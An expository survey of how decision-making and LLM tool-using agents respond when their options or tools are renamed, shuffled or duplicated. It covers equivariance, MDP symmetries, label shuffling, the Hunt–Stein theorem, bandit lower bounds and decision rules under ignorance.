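# Robustness of Decision-Making and Tool-Using Agents to the Relabelling of Options and Tools

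## What does it mean to relabel an agent's options?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions step by step and sees the result of each before it chooses the next. At every step it has a set of options, such as moves in a game, answers to a question or pieces of software that it can run. Each option reaches the agent under a label, which is a name or a place in a list, and whoever built the system often chose that label arbitrarily. Relabelling changes the label but not the option, as when a programmer renames a weather service that works exactly as before. An agent is robust to relabelling if it goes on choosing the same underlying option whatever its name or position. Many agents are not, including some built on capable language models.

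An agent's policy, written π(a | x), gives the probability that the agent takes action a after seeing x. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, usually place the policy inside a Markov decision process, a model of the world made up of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state. The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, which has a single state and several actions, called arms, with unknown rewards. The agent has to find the best arm by trying them. The arms are traditionally numbered, and an arm's number isn't expected to affect its reward.

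### How a language model calls a tool

Suppose an agent answers questions about the weather using two tools: `get_weather` returns the current conditions in a city, and `get_forecast` returns the forecast for a city on a given date. If a user asks whether it will rain in Paris tomorrow, the agent can find the answer only with `get_forecast`.

A language model takes in and produces text, so an application has to describe tools to it in text. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes a five-step loop. The application sends the model the user's question and a list of tools, and the model replies with a tool call. The application runs the corresponding code and sends back the result, and the model then either writes its answer or calls another tool. Each entry in the list has a name, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema that specifies the format of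 its arguments. OpenAI's software inserts these entries into the system message, the block of instructions at the start of the model's input. Anthropic's template, printed in its guide *Define tools*, puts the tool definitions between some formatting instructions and the developer's own prompt.

To answer the question about Paris, the model should write the name `get_forecast` with the city and tomorrow's date as arguments. The application uses the name to find and run the right function, and any unique string would work for that. But a tool's name is also part of the text in the model's input, and like the rest of that text, it affects what the model writes next.

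Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, describe this in terms of policies. The agent's policy takes in a description of the environment, the task, the interface (the name, description and call format of every action) and the observations so far. It outputs a text call, which the environment parses and executes if the call is valid.

A model assigns probabilities to fragments of text, so the probability that it chooses a given tool has to be calculated from them. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) multiplies the probability that the model opens a tool call by the probability of each tool's name, rescaled so that the listed names sum to one. Suppose the weather agent opens a call with probability 0.9, and then writes `get_forecast` with probability 0.88 and `get_weather` with probability 0.11. The other 0.01 falls on strings that match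 no tool. The forecast tool gets 0.9 × 0.88/0.99 = 0.8, the current-weather tool gets 0.1, and answering without a tool gets the remaining 0.1.

Many agents now receive their tool lists through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which a server offers tools to any compatible AI application. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), and its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's July 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Relabelling is routine in this setting because a tool's name has to be unique only within its own server. Two servers may each offer a tool named `search`, and the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), advises applications that combine them to tell the tools apart, for instance by prefixing each name with a server identifier. The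 same tool can then appear under different names in different applications. Microsoft Research's *Tool-space Interference* examined nearly 1,500 MCP servers from public registries and lists name collisions first among common problems.

### Five changes to the same two tools

Relabelling experiments alter the tool list in several ways, which differ in how they affect the information an agent has. The table shows five of them applied to the weather agent. In every row, the original tools still do exactly what they did before.

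| Change | The list afterwards | Information in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | `access_weather`, `access_forecast` | Nearly all kept |
| Neutral name | `function_01`, `function_02` | Removed |
| Names shuffled among tools | The current-weather tool bears the name `get_forecast`, and the forecast tool `get_weather` | False |
| New order | The same names, with the forecast tool first | Kept, unless the order meant something |
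| Added duplicate | A third tool, `get_forecast_2`, does the same as `get_forecast` | Kept, with one more option |

The mildest change to a name is to replace it with a synonym. *EO-Gym* (2026), a test environment for agents that analyse satellite images, replaces only the first word of each tool's name, so that `compute_vegetation_mask` becomes `derive_vegetation_mask`. Synonyms are seldom perfect, and the same scheme turns "zoom" into "widen", which is close to the opposite of zooming in on a picture.

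A neutral name removes whatever information the old name conveyed. Whether this makes the task harder depends on the description. Gu and colleagues keep a detailed description beside every meaningless name, so their agents never have to guess a tool's function from its name alone. Tajdini and colleagues do the same when they rename `forecast(city, date)` to `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)`. If both weather tools were described only as "weather service", the same renaming would leave the agent no way to tell them apart, and we could infer little about robustness from a drop in its score.

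Shuffling leaves each tool's effects unchanged and its description true, but gives it the name of a different tool. This is still a relabelling by the strict definition (a change of names or order that leaves every option's effects unchanged), but it differs from the first two because the names and descriptions contradict each other. A wrong choice after shuffling may show that the agent trusted the name, whereas a wrong choice after neutral renaming would show that it had not used the description well. A score that pools the two kinds of renaming is therefore hard to interpret.

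Changing the order of the list should be harmless for an agent that reads all of it. Under the MCP specification, servers should return their tools in the same order each time, but this is for efficiency, because a stable list lets applications reuse text that the model has already processed.

Adding a duplicate does not fit the strict definition, because it enlarges the set of options. Tajdini and colleagues use a looser test, under which a change preserves the meaning of an interface if the tool that solves the task is still available and still solves it. Adding an exact copy passes this test. So does adding a "degraded twin", their term for a copy that is described as slower or deprecated, or whose arguments no longer fit the task. They also count adding a cheaper equivalent as leaving the task unchanged. The task is the same, but the best option has changed, so an agent that carries on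 as before makes a small mistake.

Some changes to an interface are not relabelling. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents on tools that keep their names and descriptions of purpose but take arguments in a different format. For example, a date is split into year, month and day, or a temperature must be converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Converting units was the hardest of the four changes tested. An agent can fail at this by getting the arithmetic wrong after picking the right tool, which is a different weakness from depending on labels.

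### Invariance and equivariance

In mathematics, invariance and equivariance describe how a function responds to a systematic change in its input. Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, define both for a list x and a reordering s. A function f is invariant if f(x[s]) = f(x), so reordering the input does not change the output. A function h is equivariant if h(x[s]) = h(x)[s], so the output is reordered in the same way as the input. Adding up a list is invariant, because 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 are equal. Doubling every entry is equivariant, because (3, 5) gives (6, 10) and (5, 3) gives (10, 6).

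For an agent, let x be everything in its input, including the tool list, and let σ be a relabelling. Write σx for the same input with every label replaced wherever it occurs, and σa for the same option under its new label. The policy is equivariant if, for every option, every input and every relabelling under consideration,

π(σa | σx) = π(a | x).

In words, the probability of choosing an option does not depend on what label the option bears.

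The weather agent illustrates the equation. Suppose its tools are named by their place in the list, so that `function_01` is the current-weather tool and `function_02` is the forecast tool. With the earlier figures, the probabilities of `function_01`, `function_02` and no call for a question about tomorrow are (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). If the two tools are swapped and renumbered, the forecast tool becomes `function_01`. An equivariant policy then gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). An invariant policy would still give (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and so would call the current-weather tool 80% of the time.

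This is why a tool-using agent needs equivariance, though people often speak loosely of wanting "invariant" behaviour. After a renaming, the agent should choose the same underlying tool, but the text of its call has to change to match the new name. An agent that keeps using the old name gets an "unknown tool" error from an MCP server. Tajdini and colleagues make the same point about training methods that push a model to give identical outputs for two versions of an input. Such methods suit a photograph and a slightly altered copy, which should both get the answer "cat", but identical outputs would be wrong when tools are renamed. The text should be invariant only when the tools are reordered and keep their names, because the correct call is then the same string and the equation reduces to invariance.

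A policy that chooses between the two tools by tossing a fair coin is perfectly equivariant but useless, so satisfying the equation does not show competence. Equivariance also need not reduce the reward an agent can obtain, at least when the agent can see what its options do. In *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020) study decision processes with symmetries, which are transformations of states and actions that leave all rewards and transition probabilities unchanged. Their example is a pole balanced on a cart, where a pole falling left calls for the mirror image of the response to one falling right. They merge equivalent state-action pairs, find a policy for the resulting smaller problem, and carry it back to the original. The resulting policy is equivariant, and it is optimal if the policy for the smaller problem was optimal. Relabelling is a symmetry of this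 kind once the displayed tool list counts as part of the state, because rewards and transitions do not depend on names.

The same construction gives a rule for duplicates, which the equation alone does not cover. When several actions merge into one, van der Pol and colleagues divide the merged action's probability equally among the original actions. If an exact copy of the forecast tool were added to the list, the tool's 0.8 would be split into 0.4 for each copy. The researchers note that other divisions are possible, and for exact copies any split of the 0.8 earns the same reward.

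### Numbers and names

The equation is hardly controversial in the older literature on choice. Ragain and Ugander (2019), in *Choosing to Rank*, study ways of breaking a ranking down into a series of choices, and they assume that relabelling the ranked items only relabels the choices. (They call this label-invariance, though in the terms above it is equivariance.) As an example of a rule that violates the assumption, they give one that returns "item 1 chosen from the full set" for every ranking. They call this rule "quite pathological" and know of no plausibly useful rule that breaks the assumption. Similarly, a classical bandit algorithm identifies each arm only by an index, so apart from details such as which arm it tries first, it cannot treat arm 2 differently from arm 3 until rewards come in.

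A language model reads the names of its options, and people often choose those names to be informative. OpenAI advises developers to write clear and detailed function names. Anthropic recommends meaningful prefixes, such as the name of the service a tool belongs to, although it ranks detailed descriptions as by far the most important factor in tool performance. Even in a bandit problem, an agent can form expectations before its first trial if the arms are labelled with words instead of numbers, a set-up known as a semantic bandit.

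An agent that satisfies the equation sometimes cannot use the information in tools' names. Suppose the weather tools have names, `get_weather` and `get_forecast`, but no descriptions. If we swap the names and then the positions, the agent sees the same list as before, so σx = x. The equation becomes π(σa | x) = π(a | x), so the agent must call the two tools with equal probability. A person given the same list would call `get_forecast` and would nearly always be right.

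Full and accurate descriptions remove most of this conflict, because the agent can then identify the forecast tool without its name. But real descriptions are often short and sometimes out of date. Names are usually accurate, so an agent that ignores them loses useful evidence. If it relies on them, though, it can make mistakes when a name is misleading, and a guarantee established under one set of labels may not hold under another. How much the agent should rely on a name therefore depends on what else it can learn about the option, either from its description or by trying it.

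## Why can an agent that depends on labels behave arbitrarily?

Renaming an agent's options changes the agent's input but not which option is best. An agent that reads labels can respond differently to each set of names, and the definition of a policy puts no limit on how differently, so good behaviour under one set of names does not guarantee good behaviour under another. Shuffling the labels at random before the agent sees them gives the same expected performance under every naming, and statisticians have known a version of this result since the 1940s. However, shuffling also destroys the information that labels often carry.

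### Renaming leaves the best policy unchanged

Joosten and Küfer (2022), in *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes*, define a relabelling as a one-to-one renaming σ of states and actions that preserves all the probabilities:

p(t, r | s, a) = p′(σt, r | σs, σa).

The left side is the probability that action a in state s leads to state t with reward r, and the right side is the corresponding probability in the renamed process. Joosten and Küfer state that the optimal policies of the two processes correspond one to one. They prove this in one sentence, on the grounds that only names have changed, but we can check the claim with value iteration, a standard method of computing an optimal policy.

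Value iteration begins by assigning every state the value 0. In each round it scores every action by its expected immediate reward R plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

Qₖ₊₁(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₜ p(t | s, a) Vₖ(t).

The new value Vₖ₊₁(s) is the highest score among the actions available in s. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

All values start at 0, so each state initially has the same value as its renamed counterpart. Suppose this is still true after k rounds. An action and its renamed counterpart have the same expected reward and lead to corresponding states with the same probabilities, so they get the same score in the next round. Each state's new value is its highest score, so the new values also match. By induction, the values in the two processes agree after every round. They converge to the values of an optimal policy, which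 picks a highest-scoring action in each state, so an action is optimal exactly when its renamed counterpart is.

When a user asks the weather agent about tomorrow, calling the forecast tool earns 1 and ends the task, while calling the current-weather tool earns 0 and leaves the question open. With γ = 0.9, the forecast tool scores 1 and the current-weather tool 0 in the first round. In the second, they score 1 and 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and further rounds change nothing. If `function_01` is the current-weather tool and `function_02` is the forecast tool, the final scores in list order are (0.9, 1). Swapping the names gives (1, 0.9), and the forecast tool is still the better choice.

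An optimal agent may still use labels to break ties. Agastya and Slinko's *Axioms for a Class of Algorithms of Sequential Decision Making* describes a rule for two actions under which the agent prefers action 1 whenever two different records of past rewards have the same total utility.

A relabelling is the simplest kind of MDP homomorphism, a mapping between decision processes that preserves rewards and transition probabilities but may also merge equivalent states and actions. Ravindran and Barto (2001) developed this approach in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* to exploit symmetries that earlier methods missed. Those methods merged two states only if actions with the same name had the same effects in both. Joosten and Küfer point out that such methods cannot merge rotated positions in tic-tac-toe or Go, because rotating the board changes the names of the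 moves.

*Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) reports that the mapping also preserves the value of policies that are not optimal. If we change the names and translate a poor policy's choices to match, the policy performs exactly as poorly as before. In *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control*, Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for robots that have to move several objects to assigned places. Reordering the list of objects together with their goals does not change the optimal action. The robot's actions keep their names, so its optimal policy is invariant.

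### How much a test under one naming can establish

There are K! ways to assign K names to K options, or 120 for five options and 3,628,800 for ten. New names allow more assignments.

Five names can be assigned to five tools in 120 ways, so an agent that reads labels can receive 120 different inputs from the same tools. A policy is any rule that assigns action probabilities to inputs, so its behaviour on each input can be independent of its behaviour on the rest. For example, a policy could call the best tool under the naming that a developer tested and the worst tool under the other 119. If scores run from 0 to 1, a perfect score under one naming guarantees an average of only 1/120 across all of them, and the lowest score could still be 0.

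A less contrived example is an agent that always calls `function_03`. The right tool has this name in 24 of the 120 namings, so a developer who tests the agent under any of those 24 will see it succeed every time, even though it always fails under the other 96. An equivariant policy's behaviour under one naming determines its behaviour under all 120, so testing one naming is enough.

Developers can get a weaker, statistical assurance by drawing the namings at random. An agent that fails on 10% of namings has about a 5% chance (0.9²⁹) of passing 29 independent draws, so 29 passes out of 29 are good evidence that the failure rate is below 10%. The agent could still fail on a particular naming, which matters if someone with an interest in the outcome chooses the names.

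This describes what a policy could do and doesn't estimate how much a trained language model's behaviour actually varies with the labels. Neural networks often treat similar inputs similarly, so a model may well handle `get_forecast` and `access_forecast` the same way, but this needs to be tested by experiment.

Treating each naming as a separate problem can also slow learning. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on how many episodes an agent may go through before its policy is reliably close to optimal. The bound grows with the number of state-action pairs and falls if the agent learns about equivalent pairs together. For a single choice among five tools, 120 displayed lists and five names make 600 pairs, and merging the equivalent ones leaves five, a reduction by a factor of 120. The formula in the paper's main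 theorem gives a larger reduction because it separately divides the number of actions by the number that the symmetry interchanges. For renamed tools, this would leave a single action, which can't be right because the five tools do different things.

### Shuffling the labels

Symmetrisation turns any policy π into one that treats all namings alike. At the start of a task, a program draws a relabelling σ uniformly at random from the K! possibilities. At every step, it shows π the relabelled input and translates π's choice back before carrying it out. The combination of program and policy is written π̄. Reg(π, M) is the expected regret of π on task M, meaning the reward it loses on average compared with always choosing the best option.

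Suppose the program draws a particular σ. The original policy then receives the same inputs, with the same probabilities, as it would in the renamed task σM, and its translated choices earn the same rewards. The best achievable reward is the same in M and σM, as value iteration showed. The expected regret given this draw is therefore Reg(π, σM), and averaging over the draws gives

Reg(π̄, M) = (1/K!) Σ_σ Reg(π, σM).

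An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the symmetrised policy's expected regret is no higher than the original policy's under its worst naming. Renaming the options before the program starts only reorders the K! terms in the average, so the symmetrised policy's expected regret is the same under every naming.

Simchowitz, Jamieson and Recht (2017), in *The Simulator*, prove a version of this for bandits. The number of times the symmetrised algorithm pulls an arm has a distribution equal to the original algorithm's distribution averaged over all permutations of the arms. Expected regret is the sum, over all arms, of the expected number of pulls times the gap between that arm's mean reward and the best arm's, so the equation for regret follows.

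The program has to keep the same σ for the whole task. Suppose a door opens if the agent presses either of two buttons twice in a row. An agent that always presses the button called A opens the door under both namings. If the program reshuffles the names between presses, the agent's two presses hit the same button only half the time. Reshuffling at every step still gives an equivariant policy, but the equation for regret no longer holds.

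Symmetrisation does not reduce average regret. The agent that always calls `function_03` fails under 96 of the 120 namings (80%), and its symmetrised version fails 80% of the time under each one.

Suppose now that exactly one of ten buttons gives a reward, and an agent presses buttons until it finds the right one. If it presses them in label order, it wastes no presses when button 1 gives the reward and nine when button 10 does. The symmetrised version presses them in random order, so the right button is equally likely to come in any position, and the expected waste is (0 + 1 + … + 9)/10 = 4.5 presses under every labelling. A single run still has a one-in-ten chance of wasting nine presses, however the buttons are labelled.

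No agent can guarantee an expected waste below 4.5 presses. If the labelling is random, any search order that never repeats a button wastes 4.5 presses on average, and an agent's worst labelling is at least as bad as its average. Searching in label order also wastes 4.5 presses on average if all labellings are equally likely, but it does worse if the useful item tends to come late in the list, for instance because developers add their newest and best tools at the end.

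### The Hunt–Stein theorem

The statisticians Gilbert Hunt and Charles Stein proved a general result of this kind after working together on weather forecasting for the US Army in 1945–1946. According to *Charles Stein and Invariance* (Eaton and George, 2021), they never published it because their manuscript went missing. Stein had told Erich Lehmann about the theorem, and it became widely known through Lehmann's 1950 paper.

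The theorem concerns hypothesis tests, which are rules for deciding from data whether to reject a hypothesis. A test's power is its probability of rejecting the hypothesis when an alternative is true. If the power varies from one alternative to another, a cautious statistician may choose the test whose lowest power is as high as possible. Hunt and Stein asked whether, in a problem with a symmetry, the statistician could find such a test by looking only at invariant tests. Their answer was yes, under these conditions:

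- The transformations form a group, and they turn each case of the hypothesis into another case of the hypothesis and each alternative into another alternative.
- Some technical requirements hold that make the probabilities well defined.
- It is possible to average over the group, at least in the limit. Formally, there is a sequence of probability distributions νₙ on the group such that |νₙ(Bg) − νₙ(B)| tends to 0 for every transformation g and every (measurable) set of transformations B.

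For any test, there is then an invariant or almost invariant test whose probability of rejection always lies between the original test's lowest and highest probabilities of rejection across the transformed versions of the problem. Its lowest power is therefore at least as high as the original's.

For a finite group g₁, …, g_N, the uniform distribution meets the third condition exactly, and the invariant test is the plain average ψ(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(gᵢx), where φ(x) is the original test's probability of rejecting the hypothesis on data x. This symmetrisation needs no translation back, because "reject" means the same after the data are transformed. *Learning Minimax Estimators via Online Learning* (2020) gives the corresponding construction for estimates, which transforms the data, computes the estimate, reverses the transformation and averages over the group. Eaton and George also describe how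 other statisticians extended the theorem to general decision problems, under similar conditions on the group.

The K! relabellings of K options form a finite group, so the third condition always holds for them. *Adversarial Monte Carlo Meta-Learning of Optimal Prediction Procedures* (2020) uses the same fact for a group that combines reorderings with shifts and changes of scale. Tool names are slightly more complicated because there are infinitely many possible strings and no uniform distribution over all of them. *Global optimality under amenable symmetry constraints* (Orbanz, 2024) considers a group of this kind, the permutations of an infinite list that move only finitely many items. Averaging over the permutations of the first n items and letting n grow satisfies the condition. In practice, a developer would shuffle a finite pool of names.

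Orbanz traces the averaging argument to convexity. The value of a convex function at an average of several points is never greater than its largest value at those points. Regret is convex because the expected regret of a random mixture of policies is the average of their regrets.

The condition on the group excludes some cases. Stein found an example in the estimation of a covariance matrix, which describes how several measurements vary together. The problem is symmetric under all invertible linear transformations of the measurements, but the best estimator that respects all these transformations has a higher risk (expected loss) than one that respects only a smaller group of them. Requiring symmetry can therefore worsen even the worst case if the group is too large. This cannot happen when relabelling finitely many options.

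### Bandit bounds that permute the arms

Simchowitz and colleagues use permutations to show how much an agent has to explore when labels are uninformative. Their agent must identify the best arm of a bandit with an error probability of at most δ, using as few pulls as possible. Earlier lower bounds gave the number of pulls an oracle would need if it knew how best to sample the arms and only had to confirm which was best. Suppose one of 100 arms has a mean reward 0.5 higher than all the others, and rewards have Gaussian noise with variance 1. The oracle bound is then on the order of log(1/δ)/0.5², or about 12 pulls for δ = 0.05, and it does not grow with the number of arms.

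The researchers then assume that the agent knows all the means but not which mean belongs to which arm, and they shuffle the arms before it starts. They prove that, when δ is at most 1/8, the expected number of pulls, averaged over the shuffles, is at least on the order of the sum of 1/Δ² over the inferior arms, where Δ is an arm's gap from the best. In the example, this sum is 99/0.5² = 396. Both figures omit constant factors, so their ratio is approximate, but the second bound grows in proportion to the number of inferior arms.

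The proof pairs each problem with another in which the best arm and one inferior arm are swapped. The agent has to give different answers to the two problems, and to get enough evidence to tell them apart, it must sample the inferior arm a substantial number of times in at least one of them. Repeating the argument for every inferior arm gives the sum.

Such a bound has to involve an average or a worst case over labellings, because it fails for some individual labellings. Simchowitz and colleagues describe an algorithm that pulls arm 1 until it can tell whether that arm is the best, then moves on to arm 2, and so on. If arm 1 is the best, the algorithm identifies it without pulling the others and needs no more pulls than the oracle. Knowing where to look matters less when the allowed error probability δ is extremely small, because confirming the answer then takes most of the pulls. When the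 gaps are of similar size, however, δ must be exponentially small in the number of arms for this to happen.

### When labels carry information

Starting with arm 1 is sensible if someone has put the most promising arm first. The main objection to shuffling is that an agent that ignores an informative label has to spend effort finding out what it could have learned from the label.

Suppose one of two buttons pays 1 at every press and the other pays 0. The agent knows this but not which button is which, and it has 100 presses. One button is labelled "pays", and the label has a 90% chance of being correct. The table gives the expected total reward of three policies.

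| Policy | Label right | Label wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press the labelled button | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Start at random, switch if the first press pays 0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Start with the labelled button, switch if the first press pays 0 | 100 | 99 | 99.9 |

The policy that does best on average uses the label and then corrects itself. It beats a random start, which ignores the label, by 0.4. A policy that never checks the label does 9.9 worse than the best policy on average, and it loses everything when the label is wrong.

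Symmetrising the third policy produces the second, since the average of 100 and 99 is 99.5. This improves the worst case by half a press and lowers the average by 0.4. Symmetrising the first policy gives one that picks a button at random and stays with it, for an expected 50 under either labelling. Shuffling removes the policy's dependence on the label but doesn't make it learn from its rewards.

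How much a label is worth depends on the task. Suppose there are T presses and the label is right with probability q. Always following the label earns qT on average, starting at random and correcting after a mistake earns T − 1/2, and starting from the label and correcting after a mistake earns T − (1 − q). Starting from the label beats starting at random whenever q is above 1/2, but the gain is never more than half a press, while the loss from never checking grows with T. If there is only one press, the agent cannot correct itself, so with q = 0.9, following the label earns 0.9 on average and choosing at random earns 0.5.

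Labels are also more useful when there are more options. Suppose a label identifies the one rewarded button among ten, again with 90% accuracy. An agent that tries the labelled button first and then searches the rest at random wastes no presses when the label is right. When the label is wrong, it wastes one press on the labelled button and an average of four on the others. Its expected waste is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 presses, against 4.5 for a random search that ignores the label. Even when the label is wrong, the agent wastes only half a press more on average than if it had ignored the label.

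All of this is consistent with the symmetrisation result, which is about either the average over all labellings, weighted equally, or the worst labelling. When accurate labels are more common than inaccurate ones, equal weights are wrong for predicting average performance, but they are still appropriate for a guarantee that has to hold whoever chooses the names.

A policy can have such a guarantee without being equivariant. The two-button agent that starts from the label and corrects itself does depend on the label, but it loses at most one press under either labelling. Success under one naming doesn't show that an agent will succeed under others, unless its policy is equivariant or there is separate evidence that it corrects its mistakes. An agent can still reasonably use a name as a first guess when it can test the guess with little loss. If a wrong first choice does lasting damage, as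 when a tool deletes files, the agent has to decide from names and descriptions alone, and any guarantee depends on their accuracy. Researchers can measure language models' regret in bandit tasks to study whether the models stop following a label once rewards contradict it.

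## How should an agent choose between options that differ only in name?

An agent that knows two options differ only in name loses nothing by taking either one. But its policy may also have to handle options that are hard to compare, copies added to the list, or other agents choosing at the same time. Decision theorists have studied these cases and found that a rule can ignore names with little loss, but that ignoring duplicates is much harder, and that agents that have to coordinate often do better if they use names.

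### Picking

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing, which is taking an option because one prefers it, from picking, which is taking one when indifferent between them. Most shoppers, for example, pick between two identical cans of soup. Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, thinks that people often pick in daily life and that government officials, too, are sometimes right to pick.

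The traditional puzzle about picking concerns Buridan's ass, a hungry animal standing midway between two identical bundles of hay with no reason to prefer either. *What can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?* argues that it can be reasonable to take an option without a sufficient reason for taking that one in particular. The ass has a good reason to eat, and either bundle would satisfy its hunger.

Stone (2011) argues in *The Concept of Picking* that people fall back on some causal process that has nothing to do with reasons when reasons don't settle a choice. In a computer program, this could be a rule such as "take the first option in the list". If the outcomes are equal, the rule does exactly as well as a random draw and makes the program's behaviour easier to reproduce. A coin toss also needs labels, because someone has to decide which option goes with heads, but a fair coin gives each option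 a probability of 1/2 either way.

This defence of picking by name requires the options to be equally good. It doesn't cover options that look equal only because the agent hasn't tried them, as in the search for one good button among ten, or options that the agent cannot compare. *Randomization vs. selection* (Danan) shows that someone who always randomises between incomparable options can make a chain of decisions that ends in a sure loss, whereas randomising between equally good options does no harm.

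For example, suppose a woman has a good seat at the opera and cannot compare it with a ticket to a football match. Someone offers to swap her seat for the match ticket, and later to swap the match ticket for a worse seat at the same opera. If she tosses a coin each time, she has a one-in-four chance of ending up with the worse seat. Danan's remedy is to select deliberately, but selecting by an arbitrary label can be worse than tossing a coin. If the worse seat is ticket 1, the match ticket 2 and the good seat ticket 3, always taking the lower number leaves her with the worse seat. She can avoid the loss by selecting in a way that fits her ranking of the two seats, for instance by treating the match as worse than both.

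### Renaming and duplicating under ignorance

In a decision under ignorance, the agent knows the outcome of each option in each possible state of the world but has no probabilities for the states. We can write the problem as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) uses axioms to study rules for such decisions, and Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz published a similar analysis in 1972. Maskin's *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979) restates both sets of axioms.

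Under the symmetry axiom, the labels of states and options are irrelevant. If we reorder the rows (options) and columns (states), the same options remain acceptable, in their new places. This is equivariance, applied to a set of acceptable options instead of to probabilities. Another axiom requires that deleting one of two identical columns not change which options are acceptable. Duplicate rows cause no trouble, because Maskin's definition of a decision rule already requires that two options with equally good outcomes in every state are both acceptable or both unacceptable, and under a further axiom of Milnor's, adding an option never changes the ranking of the others.

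These axioms determine which options are acceptable but not which acceptable option the agent takes, so an agent can satisfy every axiom and still use names to break ties.

Laplace's rule, the best-known rule for decisions under ignorance, gives every state the same probability and then maximises expected utility. It satisfies the symmetry axiom but not the duplicate-columns axiom. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives an example with two options and two states, here called "dry" and "rain". The numbers are utilities.

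| Option | Dry | Rain | Average over two states | Average after splitting rain into light and heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 5 | (8 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 | (1 + 7 + 7)/3 = 5 |

Under Laplace's rule, option 1 is better if we count one kind of rain, and option 2 is better if we count two, although the kind of rain doesn't affect the outcome of either option. Critics such as Ken Binmore regard this as a fatal problem for the rule, because nothing seems to determine how finely we should divide the states.

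Gustafsson replies that the objection rules out every plausible alternative as well. The proof needs only three options and three states:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

X has the same value in states 2 and 3, and so does Y, so we may merge those states. X then becomes (2, 1) and Y becomes (1, 2). These differ only in which state has which label, so X and Y are equally good. Y and Z are also equally good, because swapping states 1 and 3 turns one into the other. It follows that X and Z are equally good. But Z is better than X in state 2 and no worse in the others, so any sensible rule should rank Z above X.

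The proof assumes that the ranking is transitive and that adding an option doesn't change the ranking of the others. Every rule must therefore violate at least one condition, and Gustafsson lists which ones the best-known rules violate. Maximin, which judges each option by its worst outcome, fails to prefer Z to X because both have a worst outcome of 1. Leximin, which compares the next-worst outcomes when the worst are equal, does prefer Z, but splitting a state can change its ranking.

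Arrow and Hurwicz kept the axiom about duplicate states but weakened the requirement to prefer options that do better. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that such a rule can depend only on each option's best and worst outcomes. Suppose one option pays 1 in 99 states and 0 in the hundredth, and another pays 0 in those 99 states and 1 in the hundredth. Merging the 99 states reduces the options to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so they must rank equally. Few people would accept this if the states had even roughly comparable probabilities.

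Renaming alone creates no such difficulty. Laplace's rule satisfies all of Gustafsson's conditions except the one about splitting states. A principled way of counting states would fix this failure, and Gustafsson considers treating two states as distinct only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. But he notes that nearly any split would then qualify, so the number of states would probably become enormous.

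### An argument that symmetry leads to contradiction

Afonso (2026), in *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness*, applies a renaming principle to probabilities of action and derives a contradiction. He wrote the post for a competition on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. According to the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), the entries responded to a series by Anthony DiGiovanni on how impartial altruists can decide when they are unaware of many possible consequences. In that series, an agent's beliefs may be a set of probability distributions that are not weighted by plausibility.

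Suppose there are two buttons, A and B, and a lamp. Under distribution D₁, pressing A certainly lights the lamp and pressing B certainly doesn't. Under D₂ it is the other way round. The agent's beliefs are the set {D₁, D₂}. Afonso assumes three principles:

- Consequentialism: the probabilities with which the agent acts depend only on this set of distributions over outcomes.
- Equivariance: if two actions swap consequences, they also swap probabilities.
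- Reflective stability: offered a choice between its own usual behaviour and some other behaviour, the agent keeps its own with certainty, unless some other mixture of the two would have identical consequences.

Let P(A) be the probability that the agent presses A, and suppose we swap the wires of the two buttons. By equivariance, the new probability of pressing A is the old probability of pressing B, which is 1 − P(A). But the swap turns D₁ into D₂ and D₂ into D₁, so the set is unchanged, and by consequentialism the probability of pressing A is unchanged too. Therefore P(A) = 1 − P(A), so P(A) = 1/2. An agent that always presses the first button listed may lose nothing, but it isn't equivariant.

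Now suppose the agent can either press a button itself or hand control to another agent that presses A with probability 75%. If it keeps control, the lamp lights with probability 50% under both D₁ and D₂. If it hands over control, the lamp lights with probability 75% under D₁ and 25% under D₂. By reflective stability, the agent keeps control.

Afonso then adds a coin toss after the handover decision. On heads, whoever is in control presses a button as before. On tails, the lamp lights under D₁ and stays dark under D₂, whatever anyone does. This time, the other agent always presses B.

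| Situation | Lamp lights if the agent keeps control (D₁, D₂) | Lamp lights if it hands over (D₁, D₂) |
|---|---|---|
| No coin toss | 50%, 50% | 75%, 25% |
| Coin toss after the decision | 75%, 25% | 50%, 50% |

Reflective stability again requires the agent to keep control, so here it must choose the prospect (75%, 25%) over (50%, 50%). In the first situation, it had to choose (50%, 50%) over (75%, 25%). Consequentialism requires the agent to make the same choice in both situations because they offer the same two prospects, so the principles contradict each other.

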